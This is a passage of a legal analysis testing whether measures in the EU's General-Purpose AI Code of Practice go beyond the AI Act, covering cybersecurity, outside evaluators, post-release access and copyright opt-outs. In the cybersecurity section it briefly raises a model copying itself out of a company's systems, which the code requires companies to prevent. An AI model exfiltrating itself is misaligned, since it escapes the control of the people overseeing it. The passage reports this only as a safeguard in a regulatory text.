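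The EURES case is still an imperfect guide to the AI Act. The EURES regulation left the Commission to work out how the cooperation would operate, and the Commission's decision mainly organised public services and partners who chose to join. The AI Act imposes duties on private companies, which risk fines. A court might well demand a closer connection to the Act's text before accepting a burdensome measure as mere detail. The analogy is strongest for systemic risk, where Article 56 itself calls for procedures, and weaker for copyright policy.

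### Three replies to the overreach claim

On one view, a measure in the code cannot add a legal duty, because no company has to sign the code. The chairs of the safety working groups described their chapter as specifying "a way of complying" with some of the Act's duties, in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) also notes that providers can use other appropriate methods.

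Ebers anticipated this reply. He conceded that providers could "in theory" use other means but expected the code to influence how the Commission interprets and enforces the duties. That could happen without anyone deciding to make the code compulsory. An official who must judge whether a provider's security is "adequate" needs something to compare it with, and the code is the only detailed text that the Commission has found adequate. If the provider does something different, the official will ask why. After enough such cases, providers may have to show that their methods are as good as the code's, even though the Commission should have to show that they breached the Act.

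CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gave some support to this prediction by describing the safety chapter as the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from developers of the most advanced models. However, a company that does much less than a sensible reading of "adequate" requires was already at risk of breaching the Act. Judging companies against the voluntary code is a problem only if officials use it to enforce a measure that corresponds to no duty in the Act, or to reject an equally good alternative. The code's wording cannot show whether they will.

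The words "at least" in Article 56(2) set a minimum, so a defender of the Code can argue that the legislature expected codes to go beyond the duties. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* develops this into a positive case for extra measures, arguing that EU codes have three functions: they translate legal duties into technical terms, spread good practice, and let companies volunteer for more than the law requires.

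The same analysis also identifies the weakness in this defence. Signing a code is one voluntary choice, and accepting measures that exceed the law is another. If regulators enforce those additional measures as strictly as the rest, companies lose their reason to accept them. The analysis proposed clearly separating these measures from the code's other commitments, protecting companies that try in good faith to do more, or dividing the code into tiers. The final safety chapter does none of these. It phrases its measures as things "Signatories will" do and has no separate category for optional extras.

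The phrase "at least" therefore permits additional measures but does not give them the force of law. A signatory that ignores a measure unrelated to Articles 53 and 55 breaks a promise but does not breach either article. The promise could still affect a fine for something else, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

The best reply is that general duties need detail. In *Parliament v Commission*, the Court treats filling in details as a normal use of implementing powers. If Article 55 requires a company to report an incident "without undue delay" and the code gives a number of days, the code is specifying a duty the company already has.

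The need for detail does not justify every provision, though. The Act is vague about how fast a company must report, so a deadline makes an existing duty more precise. But the Act does not cover some other subjects. A code that required companies to publish their annual spending on safety would add a duty, because it would not make any of the eight duties more precise. Critics often mistake details of an existing duty for a new duty, and defenders sometimes make the opposite mistake.

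### What the July 2026 amendment changed

The EU changed the legal basis for Ebers's argument in 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The reason, according to Recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation, is that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity, so formal approval is not strictly necessary. Providers should be able to rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. The legislature removed the equivalent power for the code on labelling AI-generated content at the same time.

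The Commission does not appear to have used its power to approve the general-purpose AI code before it lost that power. The AI Office and the Board published their adequacy assessments on 1 August 2025, and the Commission treated those as sufficient. Recital 41 mentions no existing code that would lose approved status.

Ebers's claim that the code needed an implementing act to take effect has therefore failed. It was a reasonable reading of an unclear provision in April 2025, but the Commission endorsed the code without one that August, and the amended Act now allows only that procedure. His conclusion also fails, because there is no implementing act through which the Commission could have exceeded its powers. The limits in Article 291 are still valid, but they no longer apply to the endorsement of a code.

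Ebers's claim that the code is part of EU law holds only in a weaker form. Recital 41 rules out the presumption of conformity on which he based his comparison with standards, but the Court could still treat the code as a non-binding measure that helps to apply the Act. The amendment also does not settle whether the drafters added requirements. That depends on the content of each measure, and the final text has to be assessed separately because Ebers was writing about the third draft.

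Article 291 could also become relevant again. The amendment kept the Commission's power under Article 56(9) to set common rules by implementing act. If the Commission copied a measure from the code into such rules, a company could make Ebers's argument almost unchanged, and the reply that nobody has to sign the code would no longer apply.

Under the amended Article 56(6), as adopted by the European Parliament and Council, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The Commission must therefore check whether the code leaves anything out, but the paragraph doesn't expressly require it to check whether the code goes beyond them. Critics of the code may regret this change, because an implementing act would at least have been subject to the ban on supplementing the Act.

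### Who could challenge the code?

A signatory has little reason to sue over a code it accepted voluntarily. A signatory that comes to dislike the code can stop relying on it and demonstrate compliance another way, which is cheaper and quicker than litigation.

A company that refused to sign the code has more reason to challenge it but faces a procedural obstacle. Under Article 263 TFEU, the EU courts can annul acts that have binding legal effects. The code does not bind non-signatories, so a court would probably reject a direct challenge as inadmissible. Parliament and the member states can bring such actions more easily than companies can, as Parliament did over EURES, but they also need a binding act to challenge. An implementing act approving the code would have met that requirement.

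A non-binding EU text can be challenged indirectly, through a national court. In *Fédération bancaire française* (C-911/19, 2021), the French regulator had announced that it would follow European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks should design and oversee retail products. A French banking federation challenged that announcement in a French court. The Court of Justice held that the federation could not have sued for annulment of the guidelines, because they were not binding. But it agreed to examine their validity at the French court's request, and found that the Authority had stayed within the powers the legislature gave it.

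The case helps critics because it makes the limits of a mandate enforceable even for a document that is formally only advice. But a similar challenge to the code would be hard to bring. The Banking Authority, an EU body, wrote its own guidelines, while outside experts wrote the code. The banks could also challenge their national regulator's decision in a national court, whereas the Commission alone enforces Chapter V of the AI Act.

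A contract dispute could also bring the code before a national court. If a customer required its AI supplier to follow the code and the two disagreed about what a measure meant, a judge could refer the question to the Court of Justice, as the Irish Supreme Court did in the gravel case.

The question would most likely reach a court through a challenge to a fine. A fine is a binding decision, so the company could go directly to the EU courts. It could argue that the Commission had punished it for departing from the code when the Act required only an adequate result. The court would then have to decide what the duty requires and whether the disputed measure was the only way to fulfil it.

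### A three-question test

No court has ruled whether a measure in the code goes beyond the Act, but the Act and the cases suggest three questions to ask about each measure.

**Does the Act contain wording that the measure specifies?** The wording should come from Article 53 or 55, or from the annexes they refer to. It is not enough that a recital alone supports the measure, or that the measure serves one of the Act's general aims. In *Parliament v Commission*, the Court first examined the regulation's aims, then asked separately whether the Commission had supplemented the regulation. Nearly everything in the code serves safety or fundamental rights in some way, so a test based on aims alone would exclude almost nothing.

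Some measures, such as regular reporting to the AI Office, are based only on Article 56. The drafters did not invent them, but companies that haven't signed the code don't have to follow them.

**Is the measure one reasonable way of meeting that duty?** This question reflects the Court's phrase "necessary or appropriate" and the requirement in Article 56(2)(d) that risk procedures be proportionate. The measure has to contribute to the result the duty requires, at a cost that is reasonable for the risk. It does not have to be the cheapest or best method available.

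**Does the code allow other methods?** A code that accepts only one method gives companies less freedom than the law does. Signatories can use another method by leaving the code, so the more informative question is whether they can do so without leaving.

If nothing in the AI Act's wording supports a measure, the measure adds a duty, and Meta's accusation is correct for it. If the wording supports it but the measure is unreasonable in practice, it is disproportionate. If the measure is reasonable but allows no alternative, the drafters have turned one lawful option into a requirement for signatories. This overreach is milder because the signatories agreed to it, but it becomes more serious if the AI Office applies the same measure to providers that didn't sign.

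### Applying the test to cybersecurity

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure. The corresponding part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Commitment 6 in the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), is far more specific than the Act.

Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal", which states the attackers that its protections are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect. In setting the goal, the company has to consider what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. Measure 6.2 then requires protections that meet the goal, and Appendix 4 lists them in five groups. For example, companies should:

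- keep a secure register of every device and location that holds the model's parameters;
- encrypt stored parameters with at least 256-bit security;
- check at least every six months who has access to unreleased parameters;
- run background checks on staff who could obtain them;
- isolate models so that they cannot copy themselves out of the company's systems.

None of these details appears in Article 55, but the commitment as a whole easily passes the first question. It specifies what "adequate" means, and it aims to prevent unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft, which closely matches the concerns in recital 115. Samwald and colleagues list the legal text for every commitment, although here they cite Article 55(1) rather than the relevant point, (d).

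The last item on the list also specifies the existing duty, though less directly than encryption does. Cybersecurity normally means protection against people, but a model that copied itself to an outside server would cause the same kind of leak that the duty is supposed to prevent.

On the second question, naming the attackers is reasonable, because nobody can judge whether protection is adequate without knowing what it must withstand. Measures that keep out a thief may not stop an employee who has access. The code requires a company to withstand a hostile state's intelligence service only if the company should expect such an attack, which is likely for the most capable models. Companies can also introduce the protections in stages as a model becomes more capable, which helps keep the cost in proportion to the risk.

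The code also does fairly well on the third question. Appendix 4 generally pairs an objective with a method, such as preventing unauthorised access to stored parameters by encrypting them. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may replace a listed method with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the replacement in its report to the AI Office. The objectives and the two minimum groups of attackers are fixed. This leaves a company less freedom than the word "adequate" alone would, but even under that word it would struggle to defend a security programme that ignored theft by its own staff.

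On one point the code requires less than the Act's wording suggests. Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than another model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing the less capable one. Article 55(1)(d) contains no such exception, and it covers the provider's physical infrastructure as well as the model. A signatory that uses the exemption would therefore still have to show that its protection is adequate, and could not cite a measure in the code to do so.

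## Outside evaluators for the most capable models

The code generally expects people from outside the company to test a model with systemic risk before its release. More critics accused this measure of overreach than any other measure in the code. They said that the AI Act contains no such duty, and CCIA Europe added that legislators had refused to include one.

### Outside testing in the wording of the Act

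Article 55(1)(a), as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires model evaluations to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but does not specify who should carry them out. A company could use its own staff or hire an outside laboratory.

The European Commission's *Recital 114* does address who does the testing, stating that providers should perform the necessary evaluations, including adversarial testing, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft concludes that providers are free to choose between the two. This reads slightly too much into the recital, because "as appropriate" makes the answer depend on the circumstances, and the AI Office or a court could decide that in-house testing was inappropriate for a particular model. But the word "or"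 must have some effect too, and it would have very little if in-house testing were never enough for a new model.

Annex XI, unlike a recital, is binding. Section 2, which lists extra documentation for models with systemic risk, requires a detailed description of the measures for "internal and/or external adversarial testing", where applicable (*Annex XI* (2024)). A company must therefore describe its testing, but need not commission any from outsiders. A company that tested only in-house could complete the entry truthfully, so the wording seems to allow for companies that do so. The annex is better evidence for the critics than the recital is.

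Other parts of the Act explicitly provide for outside assessment, but Article 55 does not. A notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU rules, must assess certain biometric systems. Article 92 lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf.

Besides adversarial testing, the Act imposes a separate duty in point (b) to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which Ebers overlooked in concluding on Verfassungsblog that the Act "only calls for adversarial testing". Under Article 56(2)(d), the code is meant to set out procedures for this duty, so it can address who carries out the work. It is harder to say whether the code can require a company to use outside evaluators as well as its own staff.

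### Did legislators reject the idea?

The published positions of Parliament and the Council give only limited support to the claim by CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project that negotiators had "explicitly rejected" mandatory external assessments.

Parliament's text of June 2023 came closest to requiring outside evaluators. Its Article 28b required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with appropriate methods, "such as with the involvement of independent experts". It used similar words for checking a model's performance, safety and cybersecurity. But independent experts were only an example, so a developer could have complied by using another appropriate method. The article also applied to all foundation models, not only the most capable.

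Article 4b of the Council's December 2022 position extended the requirements for high-risk AI to general-purpose systems that could be used for high-risk purposes, and let providers assess their own conformity through internal control.

The final Article 55 does not mention independent experts. Outside testing remains only as one option in recital 114 and Annex XI. On these texts alone, "explicitly rejected" would be a poor description, because Parliament had never clearly proposed making outside testing mandatory.

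CCIA may have had a later proposal in mind. In October 2023, the Council presidency reportedly floated regular testing by outside experts for the most capable foundation models, which is much closer to the code's measure. If the reports were accurate, CCIA is right that negotiators had the option of making such testing mandatory and adopted a text without it.

Their reasons for the omission are unknown. They may have thought compulsory outside testing was wrong for these models, or they may have decided to leave the question to the code, since codes of practice entered the negotiations only weeks later and were meant to set out risk-assessment procedures under Article 56.

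The history still makes it harder to argue that Article 55 implicitly obliges every provider to hire outside evaluators. If the Commission fined a non-signatory simply for testing in-house, the company could reply that the legislature had left that duty out. But the history doesn't stop companies from promising outside testing in a voluntary code.

### How the measure changed

According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, the November 2024 draft would have committed signatories to ensuring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. The chairs and vice-chairs revised the measure in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert,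 Samwald and colleagues, 2025). The final version is in Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues.

| | Second draft, Commitment 16 | Third draft, Commitment II.11 | Final text, Appendix 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders do before release | Relevant parts of the risk assessment | Systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations | Model evaluations |
| When signatories need them | The company cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or it lacks the expertise or information to assess the risk itself | Always, unless the model "can be deemed sufficiently safe" | Always, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model |
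| If the company finds no qualified outsider | It assesses the risk itself and explains why | Not covered in the commitment itself | It evaluates the model itself and allows for the extra uncertainty |
| Smaller companies | General principle of simpler compliance | General principle of simpler compliance | May ask the AI Office for support, but have no exemption |

The chairs explained their reasoning in the second draft. Some participants wanted stricter requirements than in the first draft, while others wanted outside assessment to be voluntary. Providers said there were too few assessors and feared the measure would become a system of prior approval. In response, the chairs specified when outside assessment was appropriate, which they described as "in line with our interpretation of Recital 114". They also clarified that a company could disagree with its assessors if it recorded the disagreement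 in its report to the AI Office.

The second draft follows recital 114 more closely than any other version. The recital calls for internal or external testing "as appropriate", and the draft sets conditions meant to define when external testing is appropriate. Setting conditions is a normal way to make such a phrase usable, though critics could dispute the ones chosen.

The stricter third draft made outside assessment the rule for any model that was not sufficiently safe, instead of limiting it to particular risks that met the conditions. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed the change because providers would find it harder to "self-exclude".

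Microsoft, by contrast, proposed in its April 2025 paper that the code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when three conditions were all met: the model posed additional risks, the company lacked expertise, and qualified assessors were available. The second draft had conditions similar to the first two, but either one was enough. Under Microsoft's proposal, the code would not have encouraged a company with a strong internal team to use outside assessors, however dangerous its model was.

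### The third draft under the three-question test

CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project argued that comparing drafts with one another was irrelevant because the Act was the only benchmark. That is a fair standard for judging whether any one version went too far, and the third draft meets it less well than the final text does.

The first question is whether the measure specifies wording in the Act, and Commitment II.11 does. Article 55(1) requires companies to evaluate models and assess systemic risks, and the commitment specified who should take part. CCIA's claim that the measure had "no legal basis" is therefore overstated.

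It is less clear whether the commitment was a reasonable way to meet those duties. It covered entire systemic risk assessments, while recital 114 mentions outsiders only in connection with testing. A full assessment also covers how people will use the model and how well the safeguards work, so assessors would need far more confidential information than testers would. Microsoft argued that few outsiders had the necessary expertise. Even interface, a European think tank that supports external assessment, called for grants and public funding to help create enough capacity.

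The commitment fails on the third question because it did not allow other methods. Its only stated exception depended on the safety of the model. A company could not avoid outside assessment by showing that its internal team's work was just as good, although Annex XI accepts purely internal testing. Ebers and Microsoft were right about the third draft on this narrower point.

### The final text under the same test

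Samwald and colleagues narrowed the measure in the final code, which requires outsiders to carry out model evaluations but no longer whole risk assessments. The narrower requirement matches both the subject of Article 55(1)(a) and the testing mentioned in recital 114, so it passes the first question more easily than the third draft's version did.

The code also has a more precise exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than another model. The company first needs a safe reference model, which can be one that came onto the market before the code's publication or one that has since gone through the code's full risk process, with acceptable results and a report to the AI Office. The company must know the reference model well, which the code assumes if the company developed it, and must have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

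The company then has to show three things about the new model:

- it creates no materially different way for the risk to cause harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
- no known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards is likely to increase the risk materially.

The exemption applies to one risk at a time. For example, a new model might be much better than its predecessor at hacking but no better at helping someone make a biological weapon. The company would need outside evaluators for the first risk and could skip them for the second. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

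In practice, a company will often qualify when it releases a cheaper or slightly improved version of a model, but rarely when the new model is clearly more capable. This is a sensible way to apply Article 56(2)(d), which requires procedures to be proportionate to the risk.

The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it finds nobody, it can go ahead without them, but must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This largely addresses Microsoft's concern about the shortage of evaluators, since a shortage alone doesn't put a signatory in breach of the code.

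The final text also lets the company decide whether to release the model, with no veto for evaluators. The company tells the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' input affected its decision. This is much less restrictive than the prior approval that providers feared.

CCIA Europe's complaint that the final measures were still too prescriptive and disproportionate is stronger than its earlier claim about rejection, because it addresses the second question, whether the measure is reasonable. Some details support it. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so a public call followed by testing could take about eight weeks, a long time in a competitive market. Evaluators must be financially independent of the company, have relevant expertise and secure systems, and protect confidential information. Smaller companies must meet the same requirement and can only ask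 the AI Office for help, which it "may" provide.

Even so, the measure is probably proportionate. It applies only to models with systemic risk, exempts those that add little risk, and has a fallback when evaluators are unavailable. A company can also look for evaluators while still developing the model. The lack of relief for smaller companies is a weakness, but few of them can afford the computing power that puts a model in this group.

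The third question remains the problem because Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluations "in addition to" internal ones. If a model does not count as similarly safe and a qualified evaluator is available, the signatory must use one, even if it can prove that its own evaluation is just as good. The code lets signatories replace many of its security measures with equivalents, but Appendix 3.5 has no such option. A recital in the chapter says that equally effective and more efficient methods merit "consideration for wider adoption", which is too vague to count as an exemption.

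### Does "state of the art" already mean independent?

This problem would disappear if a state-of-the-art evaluation already has to include an independent check. A company that tests only in-house would then be in breach of Article 55(1)(a), so the code would not take away any freedom the Act had left to companies.

The argument has some force, because a company has an interest in good results when it tests its own model, and scientists generally trust a finding more once somebody else has reproduced it. Leading AI companies also already use outside evaluators. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft referred to the "still-evolving norms" of giving selected assessors access to models before or after release. If the best developers do this, a company that refuses may find it hard to claim that its methods are state of the art.

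But in Article 55(1)(a), "state of the art" describes the protocols and tools, and a company's own staff can use the best available tools. The code's glossary gives this reading some support, because it lists reproduction by independent third parties as one of several ways to show that a result is reproducible, along with others such as peer review or giving the AI Office the evaluation data and code. The glossary also defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, but that is the drafters' definition, and the Act doesn't define the term. Above all, the argument is hard to reconcile with Annex XI, where the phrase "internal and/or external" would make no sense if internal testing always fell short.

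So an independent check is a good way to meet the duty, and may be the only adequate way for some dangerous models, but the Act does not always require one. The final measure makes this option in the Act a requirement for signatories, with two exceptions. This is the milder kind of overreach, well short of Kaplan's "far beyond", unless the AI Office also starts rejecting non-signatories' evaluations only because no outsider took part.

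A future harmonised standard could change this conclusion. The Act refers to "standardised protocols". If European standards bodies included independent evaluation in their protocols, it would be easier to argue that the duty includes it.

### Access after release

The code also requires companies to let outsiders study a model once it is on the market. Under Measure 3.5 of the final safety chapter, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the most capable released version of the model. They must also give access to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Similarly safe models are exempt from this requirement too.

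Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing personal data. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days.

Critics paid less attention to this measure, and the chairs noted in the second draft that few respondents had objected to its first version. Microsoft objected to the second draft's promise to give evaluators time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access. It complained that these went far beyond current industry norms, rather than beyond the Act. The final text dropped "non-restrictive" and lets companies set selection criteria and security conditions.

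The legal basis for giving outside evaluators access after release is weaker than for testing before release. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from a model's use, and recital 114 gives monitoring after release as an example of how to manage them, so a company needs some way to learn what its model does in the world. But neither Article 55 nor Annex XI mentions continuing access for outsiders, let alone access to a version without its usual safeguards, which the company may never have released. The measure also lists many other monitoring methods, such as user feedback and rewards for finding flaws, which signatories need only take into account. Access for outside evaluators is mandatory unless the model is similarly safe, although the Act gives no reason to treat it differently from the other methods.

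## Copyright measures

The five measures in the code's Copyright chapter are based on a single sentence of the AI Act, Article 53(1)(c), which requires a copyright policy. The sentence specifies only that the policy must respect opt-outs, in which rightsholders refuse to let companies mine their works. The measures also cover piracy sites, model outputs and complaints, none of which appear in the article.

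### The mining exception and the opt-out

A company that gathers web pages to train a model copies them. Under EU law, copying a protected work requires the rightsholder's consent unless an exception applies. The most important exception for AI developers covers text and data mining and is set out in Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive.

The exception applies only if the company has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out. Article 4(3) of the Directive requires an opt-out to be express and made "in an appropriate manner", such as machine-readable means for content on the public web. After a valid opt-out, the company needs a licence.

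Legislators wrote the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining before ChatGPT existed, and lawyers have since argued about whether training a language model counts as mining. The AI Act implicitly treats it as mining, since a duty to respect opt-outs from the exception would otherwise have little to do with AI models.

The Court of Justice could address the question in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar gave the Court his non-binding advice on 3 November 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), he considers training on protected works generally lawful under the exception.

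But Szpunar also advises the Court not to answer the questions about training. He argues that nothing shows Google trained Gemini on this publisher's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of press articles, the only use the publisher's right covers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The judges have begun to deliberate but have set no date for a judgment, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a report in the German trade press.

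### Can a duty to have a policy dictate its contents?

On a narrow reading of Article 53(1)(c), a company must have a copyright policy but may decide its contents. IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* notes that the Act does not specify what such a policy should contain. The Act does specify the contents of technical documentation, in Annexes XI and XII. Article 56(2) also leaves copyright policy out of the issues it lists for a code. Critics rarely made this argument, though it is better than most of those they used.

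The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the words "to comply with". A policy that committed the company to nothing would not be a policy to comply with copyright law, so the Act sets a general standard for the policy's contents. It also says that companies must respect opt-outs using "state-of-the-art technologies", and somebody has to specify which technologies those are. The law professors Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard led the work on the Code's copyright chapter. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they explained that their first measure specified what it means to "put in place" a policy.

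The code may therefore describe what a policy should contain, but each item has to help the company comply with some rule of EU copyright law, because that is the policy's purpose. A measure that only benefits rightsholders falls outside the duty, even if it costs the company little. This is how the first of the three questions, whether the measure makes wording in the Act more specific, applies to copyright.

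Measure 1.1 of the final copyright chapter (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*) clearly stays within the AI Act. Signatories write their copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date, carry it out and put named parts of the organisation in charge of it. The chapter encourages them to publish a summary but does not require it. The law firm Freshfields, in its guide to the code, *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), expects practical trouble for companies with many versions of a model, because one document has to cover them all. This is only an inconvenience, since a company with several separate policies could probably combine them into one document.

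### Paywalls and piracy sites

Under Measure 1.2, signatories that crawl the web (use automated programs to visit and copy pages) promise not to circumvent technical protections such as paywalls. They also promise not to crawl websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. The EU is to publish links to the official lists of these sites.

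The third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to exclude piracy sites, and it covered only sites with no substantial legitimate uses. The July version dropped both qualifications.

Microsoft complained that Measure 2.4 of the second draft would require providers to prove copyright compliance in advance. That objection does not apply to the final text, under which signatories must avoid listed sites and access-restricted pages but do not have to show that everything else they collect is lawful.

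The measure's legal basis is about as strong as any in the chapter. Article 4 of the Directive covers only works that the company can lawfully access, so a company that mines a pirate site cannot rely on the exception. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) describes the measure as in line with Article 53(1)(c). Szpunar's view of lawful access, as KIberblick summarises it, matches both parts of the measure: developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries of copied books, or circumvent technical protection.

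The measure is also a reasonable way of meeting the duty, because official lists spare companies from judging thousands of websites themselves. It leaves little room for other methods. This hardly matters for paywalls, since it is difficult to think of a lawful alternative to respecting them. But a company can no longer collect only the legitimate material from a listed site that also carries infringing material, which the third draft would have allowed for some sites. This is a small restriction on the freedom the Act leaves to companies, and no critic appears to have based an argument on it.

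Measure 1.2 is narrower than copyright law in two respects. It applies only to sites that an authority has already recognised as infringing, so it does not cover a new shadow library until an authority has recognised it. It also applies only to web crawling, so a company that downloaded a collection of pirated books through a file-sharing network would infringe copyright without breaching the measure.

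### Opt-outs beyond robots.txt

Website owners have long used a text file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which parts of a site to leave alone. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published a specification for it. Both the third draft and the final text commit signatories to using crawlers that read and follow these instructions. This commitment is not controversial among developers. Even *Copyright & AI* (2026), a critical post on CCIA's blog, calls the protocol "robust and universal".

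A website's owner controls its robots.txt file but often doesn't hold the rights to the works on the site. A musician whose song appears on a streaming platform, for example, cannot edit the platform's robots.txt. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, gives this reason in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) for considering robots.txt unsuitable for music and film. One alternative is to attach the reservation of rights to the work itself, as metadata in an image or audio file. *Copyright & AI* objects that anyone can alter such metadata, that websites routinely remove it, and that it does not reliably show who owns a work. Both criticisms seem right, which explains why no single method has become standard.

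The third draft committed signatories to "best efforts" to identify and comply with other machine-readable protocols. According to COMMUNIA, the chair had insisted throughout the drafting that the code could require full compliance only with robots.txt, because no other international standard existed. COMMUNIA and the rightsholders disagreed, and the July text largely adopted their position. It commits signatories to "identify and comply with" other protocols that qualify, and no longer mentions best efforts.

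A protocol qualifies if an international or European standards body has adopted it. Otherwise, it must be state of the art, technically implementable, widely adopted by rightsholders, and generally agreed on after EU-level discussions that include AI providers.

The third draft does not support CCIA's objection that spring that rightsholders could impose protocols without involving AI developers. It already required an inclusive process with AI providers for protocols that did not come from cross-industry standardisation, and the final text keeps that condition. CCIA Europe's July complaint that the processes for developing new opt-out methods were vague is fairer. Peukert and Castets-Renard do not say how many developers must agree before agreement is "general", or who decides.

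Although the process is vague, its legal basis is the most explicit in the chapter. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to identify and comply with reservations of rights, and it does not limit these to robots.txt. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* pointed out that the Directive's condition is absolute, so a company that tries hard to find an opt-out but misses it cannot use the exception for that work. The stricter July wording is therefore closer to the law than the draft it replaced.

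Copyright law may require more than the code does. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft of EU AI Act-Related General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that a German court had accepted opt-outs in natural language, such as a sentence in a website's terms of use. A Hamburg appeal court was stricter in December 2025 and held that such a sentence had not been machine-readable with the technology of 2021. Szpunar's position falls between the two. According to KIberblick, he accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended, Google's instruction for sites that refuse AI training, and thinks terms of use can also suffice if current crawlers understand them reliably. Language models read ordinary sentences rather well, so this condition may already be met.

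The measure passes on the first two questions. On the third, the code leaves companies little choice, but a company can hardly respect an opt-out without reading the format the rightsholder used.

### The Commission's list of opt-out protocols

The condition about general agreement led to a dispute in 2026. According to *Copyright & AI*, the Commission consulted on which opt-out methods to list as generally agreed and planned two workshops to reach agreement. Participants disagreed at the first, in June, and the Commission postponed the second. It had excluded trade associations representing technology companies from the workshops, which *Copyright & AI* argues left AI developers badly underrepresented. The post rejects all seven methods under discussion and warns the Commission not to "exceed its mandate" by imposing technical standards.

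This overreach claim is new because it concerns what the Commission might do under the code. The same post describes the code itself as having "translated" the Act's obligation, which is much milder than CCIA Europe's language of July 2025. If the Commission put a protocol on the list over the objections of most developers, it would break the code's own condition, and signatories could reasonably refuse to treat that protocol as agreed. Excluding trade associations does not by itself break the condition, because the condition requires the involvement of AI providers and does not mention their associations.

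Beyond defending itself, the industry has an interest in clear opt-outs. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that the opt-out system works only if companies can tell when a reservation is valid, which in practice requires standardised, machine-readable reservations. Measure 1.3 aims for the same result. By November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft planned to honour a shared robots.txt signal against AI training, according to KIberblick, so the market may provide part of the solution before the Commission finishes its list.

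### Crawler information and search engines

Signatories also have to publish information about their crawlers and how these respond to robots.txt, and offer automatic notices when the information changes. In the third draft, publication was only an example of how a company might inform rightsholders. The final version's publication requirement contradicts COMMUNIA's statement that it dropped all commitments to public disclosure.

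Article 53(1)(c) does not mention informing rightsholders, but a site owner who wants to refuse one crawler and admit another has to know the crawlers' names. The measure is therefore a sensible part of respecting opt-outs. The requirement to offer automatic notices is more specific than it needs to be, because a company could inform people just as well in other ways, so it is a mild case of overreach on the third question.

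CCIA Europe's objection to "specific requirements for search engines" concerns a different paragraph. Some publishers fear that opting out of AI training will make them harder to find in search results, which would badly hurt a news site. The third draft encouraged signatories that also run a search engine to make sure that opting out did not harm the "findability" of the content. The final text encourages them to avoid direct adverse effects on the content's indexing, which is narrower, since a search engine can index a page and still rank it far down the results.

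CCIA Europe is right that Article 53(1)(c) doesn't cover search results. The Act requires companies to respect reservations, not to make them attractive, even if one could argue that an opt-out is worthless when nobody dares to use it. So the paragraph fails the first question. It also creates no requirement. Signatories can ignore the encouragement in both versions, so it places no burden on them even though it falls outside the Act's duties. In their joint paper, providers had asked for binding measures to be separated from optional ones in this way.

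### Datasets from other companies

Developers collect some training data themselves, but they also buy or download datasets that others have crawled. The Code's drafters tried three times to address these third-party datasets before giving up.

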